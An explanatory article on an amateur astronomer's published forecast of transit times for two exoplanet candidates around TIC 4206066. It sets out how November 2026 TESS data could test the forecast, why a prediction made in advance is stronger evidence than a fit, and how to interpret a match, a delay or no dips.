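TESS was due to observe TIC 4206066 again from 31 October to 26 November 2026, and Rabtsevich had already published the times at which the star should dim. Wright, Coirault and PCWPlus.hu published their accounts between 9 and 13 October, so they cover the forecast but not the result. None of them names an astronomer who had studied the star with another telescope or gives an official candidate number. It is unclear what TESS recorded and whether anyone has since followed up the candidates.

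### The request to MIT

Rabtsevich sent his results to MIT and asked for TESS to observe the star when it was next due to cover that part of the sky. Wright reports that the request succeeded. Coirault says NASA agreed to give Rabtsevich an observing slot on TESS, and calls this a rare event.

The TESS team plans the pointings well in advance, and the strip that MIT calls Sector 110 was already on the schedule, so the request did not change where the telescope pointed. Even without it, TESS would have recorded the star every 200 seconds in its full-frame images. The request added the star to the list of those TESS records every two minutes. That list includes thousands of stars in every sector, and for each one TESS saves a cut-out, typically 11 by 11 pixels, from the roughly 67 million pixels in its four cameras.

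Wright doesn't name the programme that granted the request. Outside researchers apply mainly through the guest investigator programme, which selects proposals once a year, or the director's discretionary programme, which can add a few stars at short notice. Rabtsevich found the dips in September and had his approval by 9 October, so the discretionary programme is much more likely. Approval would mean only that someone thought the star was worth a few pixels, not that MIT had endorsed the planet.

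The two-minute data are only a limited improvement. TESS collects about the same amount of starlight during a dip whether it saves 60 measurements or 36, so the depth is no easier to measure. The finer spacing can show the edges of the dip in more detail, but the inner candidate would cross the edge of the star's disc so quickly that even the new data would include only about one measurement per edge.

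The bigger benefit is probably that the official SPOC pipeline will process them. As Tripp explains, SPOC periodically searches the two-minute data from many sectors together, then examines any detections in a separate stage called Data Validation. Signals too weak to detect in an earlier search can become detectable as more sectors accumulate. For TIC 4206066, software that neither Rabtsevich nor his AI tools wrote would then check the signals. This check might take more than one sector, though, if the earlier data on this star exist only as full-frame images.

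### The published forecast

Rabtsevich posted the predicted times on Zenodo in the week of Wright's article, about three and a half weeks before the observation began. Zenodo dates each version of a deposit, so anyone can check what he had predicted before TESS took the data. He wrote on X that a match would make the finding "a lot more serious" and that he would report a miss too.

The window lasts about 26 days and should contain eight transits of the inner candidate, or nine if the first came within about 13 hours of the start. It should also contain two transits of the outer candidate, or three if the first came within 3.7 days of the start. Pauses in the data could remove some of these transits. Losing one would hardly affect the evidence for the inner candidate but could halve it for the outer one.

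Wright describes the forecast only as a list of times when the star should dim if the planet exists. A strict test would also need a margin of error for each time, an expected depth, and a rule for what counts as a miss. Without these, Rabtsevich could describe a shallow dip that came an hour late as a success. It's unclear whether the list includes the outer candidate.

If Rabtsevich could time each of the inner candidate's earlier dips to within 10 minutes, the data from 2018 and Sector 98 together would predict its November dips to within about three minutes. The accuracy of the outer candidate's predictions would depend on whether he had matched its dips to the older data correctly. The five dips in Sector 98 alone would leave its predicted times uncertain by about an hour and a half.

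The TESS archive corrects its times to the centre of mass of the solar system, so that Earth's movement around the Sun doesn't make regular dips look irregular. TESS looks away from the Sun, so it is closer to the star than the Sun is and sees each dip up to eight minutes before the corrected time. The difference is largest for stars near the ecliptic and almost disappears near the ecliptic pole. The archive's times are also 69 seconds ahead of ordinary universal time. Comparing a forecast in one system with data in the other could make these differences look like a real shift in the transits.

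### Why a forecast is stronger evidence than a fit

A program searching for dips can choose the period and starting time that best fit the data. A search of 26 days of data for two-hour dips, with periods between half a day and 16 days, makes about 58,000 independent attempts. A signal-to-noise ratio of 3 would be worthless in such a search, because random noise exceeds it about once in 740 attempts and would produce nearly 80 such "signals" for a star with no planet.

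The forecast sets the period and starting time before anyone sees the new data, so it tests only one combination. If the average brightness at the predicted times is low by three times the margin of error, noise alone would have about a 1 in 740 chance of producing a dip at least that large. The same dip would be weaker evidence if someone had adjusted the period or starting time after seeing the data.

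Rabtsevich's earlier predictions with Claude Code lacked this safeguard, because he had already seen the dips. For the November data, the date on Zenodo shows that he made the predictions before seeing the data, so readers don't have to rely on his account.

The table shows how well the November data could test each candidate. It assumes that every dip is 200 ppm deep, lasts two hours and has a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 on its own, as in the earlier examples. The last two columns allow for slow fluctuations that double the noise.

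| Dips observed | Combined ratio | Ratio with doubled noise | Chance that real dips fall below 3 with doubled noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner candidate, eight | 11.3 | 5.7 | 0.4 per cent |
| Outer candidate, three | 6.9 | 3.5 | 32 per cent |
| Outer candidate, two | 5.7 | 2.8 | 57 per cent |
| Outer candidate, one | 4.0 | 2.0 | 84 per cent |

The test would therefore be meaningful for the inner candidate, because dips of this depth should show up clearly even in poor data. It might not be for the outer candidate, because a real planet would fail more often than it passed if the noise is high and only two dips fall in the window. The outer candidate's dips may also be shallower than 200 ppm, which would make a non-detection even less informative.

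Rabtsevich's promise to publish a miss matters because others may be making forecasts too, and readers who hear only about the successes can't allow for the ones that happen by luck. He told Wright that many people had started searching TESS data themselves since his post. Suppose 100 of them forecast dips that are really noise. If a forecast succeeds whenever its predicted time falls inside some dip that repeats every 3.18 days, two or three would succeed by luck. If the forecast dips must reach a ratio of 3 at times fixed in advance, there is only about a one in eight chance that any of them would.

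### If the dips came on time

A match would be strong evidence that the dips are real. It would say much less about what causes them. The effect of any new result on the odds is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result under one explanation ÷ chance under the other)

If the star has a planet, a match is almost certain. If the earlier dips were noise, the chance of a match with a ratio of 3 or more is about 1 in 740, so such a match raises the odds of a planet against noise by a factor of about 740. An eclipsing binary's dips are as regular as a planet's, so a match is almost certain in that case too and doesn't change the odds of a planet against a binary.

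Suppose, for illustration, that before November there was a 40 per cent chance of a planet, a 40 per cent chance of an eclipsing binary and a 20 per cent chance of noise. After a match, the chance of noise would drop to about 0.03 per cent, and the chances of a planet and a binary would each rise to just under 50 per cent. TESS can therefore check the predicted transit times, but the theory that a planet is responsible needs other evidence, although PCWPlus.hu tells its readers that NASA's telescope will check it.

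For example, GJ 774's dips came on time in 2026, but Tripp still needed separate tests to check for eclipsing stars. Old photographic plates, Gaia's radial velocities and comparisons of odd, even and secondary dips excluded unrelated background binaries and eclipsing companions on a 4.2-day orbit. An eclipsing pair bound to one of the system's two stars remained possible but improbable. It is still unclear which of the two stars the candidate orbits, and Tripp suggests finding out with a ground-based telescope that can measure them separately. The closest comparable planet, GJ 238 b, is only 0.57 times as wide as Earth. Astronomers validated it in 2024 by combining TESS data with broadly similar ground-based measurements.

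The new data would add eight dips to the 23 that Rabtsevich had found at TIC 4206066, reducing the margin of error in the average depth by about 14 per cent. That would slightly improve the same tests for a difference between odd and even dips and for a faint second eclipse.

In a new sector, the star also falls on different pixels, with a different mix of light from its neighbours. If a neighbour is dimming, the measured depth may change between sectors. A steady depth would be mild evidence that the dips come from TIC 4206066 itself, but it wouldn't rule out a companion so close that its light always falls in the same pixels as the star's.

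Another reason to check the depth is that the November dips at TIC 4206066 could come exactly on time but be only half as deep as the earlier ones, in which case part of the original signal was probably noise. A slightly shallower dip wouldn't be surprising, because searches tend to pick out signals that noise has made look deeper than they are. At GJ 774, the average dip was 304 ± 43 ppm in the 2026 data and 365 ± 32 ppm across all eight sectors, a difference small enough to be explained by chance.

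### If the dips came late or not at all

With eight dips, the average arrival time in November should be measurable to within about three and a half minutes. Including the forecast's error gives a combined margin of four and a half minutes. A shift of more than about 14 minutes would be hard to attribute to chance.

A slightly wrong period wouldn't explain a large shift of the inner dips either. For them to arrive an hour late in November, the estimated period would have to be 34 seconds too short. That error would add up to more than five hours over the roughly 570 orbits between 2020 and Sector 98, so the dips wouldn't have matched. An hour's delay would therefore cast doubt on the dips in the older data or suggest that something was changing the period.

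The pull of the outer candidate is unlikely to explain a shift of minutes. If both planets have about three times Earth's mass, they should shift each other's transits by only seconds, because they are light and far enough apart. A heavier unseen object could cause a larger shift. Light takes 8.3 minutes to travel the distance between Earth and the Sun, so if the dips came from a pair of stars in a wide orbit around TIC 4206066, they would arrive minutes early or late as the pair moved towards us or away. A steady drift in the transit times over several years would be a reason to look for such a pair.

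For the outer candidate, a shift of an hour or two would have a more ordinary explanation. The window for its 2020 dips, extrapolated back from Sector 98, is so wide that Rabtsevich could easily have matched the wrong feature. If he picked a noise bump nine hours from the true dip, his period would be wrong by about 3.3 minutes, and the November dips would be about 1.7 hours off. A clear dip at the wrong time could still come from a planet, but the forecast would have failed, and someone would have to make a new one and wait for more data.

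If TESS recorded no dips from the inner candidate, that candidate would probably be rejected. In the example with invented numbers, finding no dips would raise the chance that the signal is noise from 20 to about 98 per cent, even if the noise were doubled. A non-detection would be much weaker evidence against the outer candidate. If the chance that its dips are real started at 50 per cent, a ratio below 3 from two dips would lower it only to about 36 per cent.

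| What TESS records | Inner candidate | Outer candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Dips on time at the expected depth | Real dimming; a planet and an eclipsing binary both still possible | Much stronger than before, if the ratio is high enough |
| Dips on time, alternately deep and shallow | Probably two stars with a 6.36-day orbit | Possibly left over from the inner dips |
| Dips an hour or more off | Doubt about the older dips, or a changing period | Probably a wrong match in the older data |
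| No dips | Almost certainly a false alarm | Inconclusive if only one or two were due |

### Checking the result

NASA has a two-month limit for releasing a sector's data, so the November measurements are due by late January 2027. The lack of an announcement in early December wouldn't mean the forecast had failed. MIT releases some full-frame images before the finished light curves, so astronomers might not have to wait for the two-minute data.

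Anyone can then do the comparison, and it takes much less work than the original search:

1. Download the star's light curve and the version of the forecast that Rabtsevich published before 31 October.
2. Remove slow changes in brightness, leaving out the predicted dips when estimating the trend so that the cleaning doesn't erase them.
3. Average the brightness during the predicted dips and compare it with the average just before and after them.
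4. Repeat the measurement at many sets of false times to see how often noise alone gives a dip as deep.

For the last step, moving each predicted time by a different random amount gives far more combinations than moving them all by the same amount, as long as the false times avoid the real dips. A 3.18-day cycle fits only about 38 separate two-hour dips, so a program that tried 10,000 uniform shifts would keep measuring the same few dozen stretches of data. It couldn't show that the chance of a lucky match was much below 1 in 38.

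It would help if someone other than Rabtsevich did this first. He has a strong reason to want a match, and cleaning the light curve involves some judgement. He could limit this problem by publishing his analysis code, along with the times, before the data come out.

### Official status and follow-up

As of the October accounts, both objects were unconfirmed candidates, and none of the accounts mentions an entry on either ExoFOP list. Registered users can submit community candidates themselves, so an entry on that list would mainly show that Rabtsevich or someone else had filled in the details. An official TESS Object of Interest carries more weight because members of the TESS team look at the signal and decide whether it deserves a number.

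That number matters because the professional follow-up network works mainly from the official list. Its members divide the work into ground-based photometry, first-look spectra, high-resolution imaging, precise radial velocities and observations with other space telescopes. Without a number, Rabtsevich would have to persuade individual astronomers to spend time on the star. A successful forecast would be a good argument for doing so, particularly if SPOC had also detected the dips.

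Even a match would mostly help them schedule observations. The inner candidate's period is 3.18 days, so each transit comes about 4.3 hours later in the day than the one before. An observatory with eight hours of darkness could cover a two-hour dip and an hour on either side for about one transit in six, or one every 19 days. For the outer candidate, even if the dips were as short as two hours, it could cover one about every 67 days, and bad weather would add another two months to the wait. Spectra don't need to coincide with a transit, so an astronomer could start by taking them on almost any clear night when the star is up.
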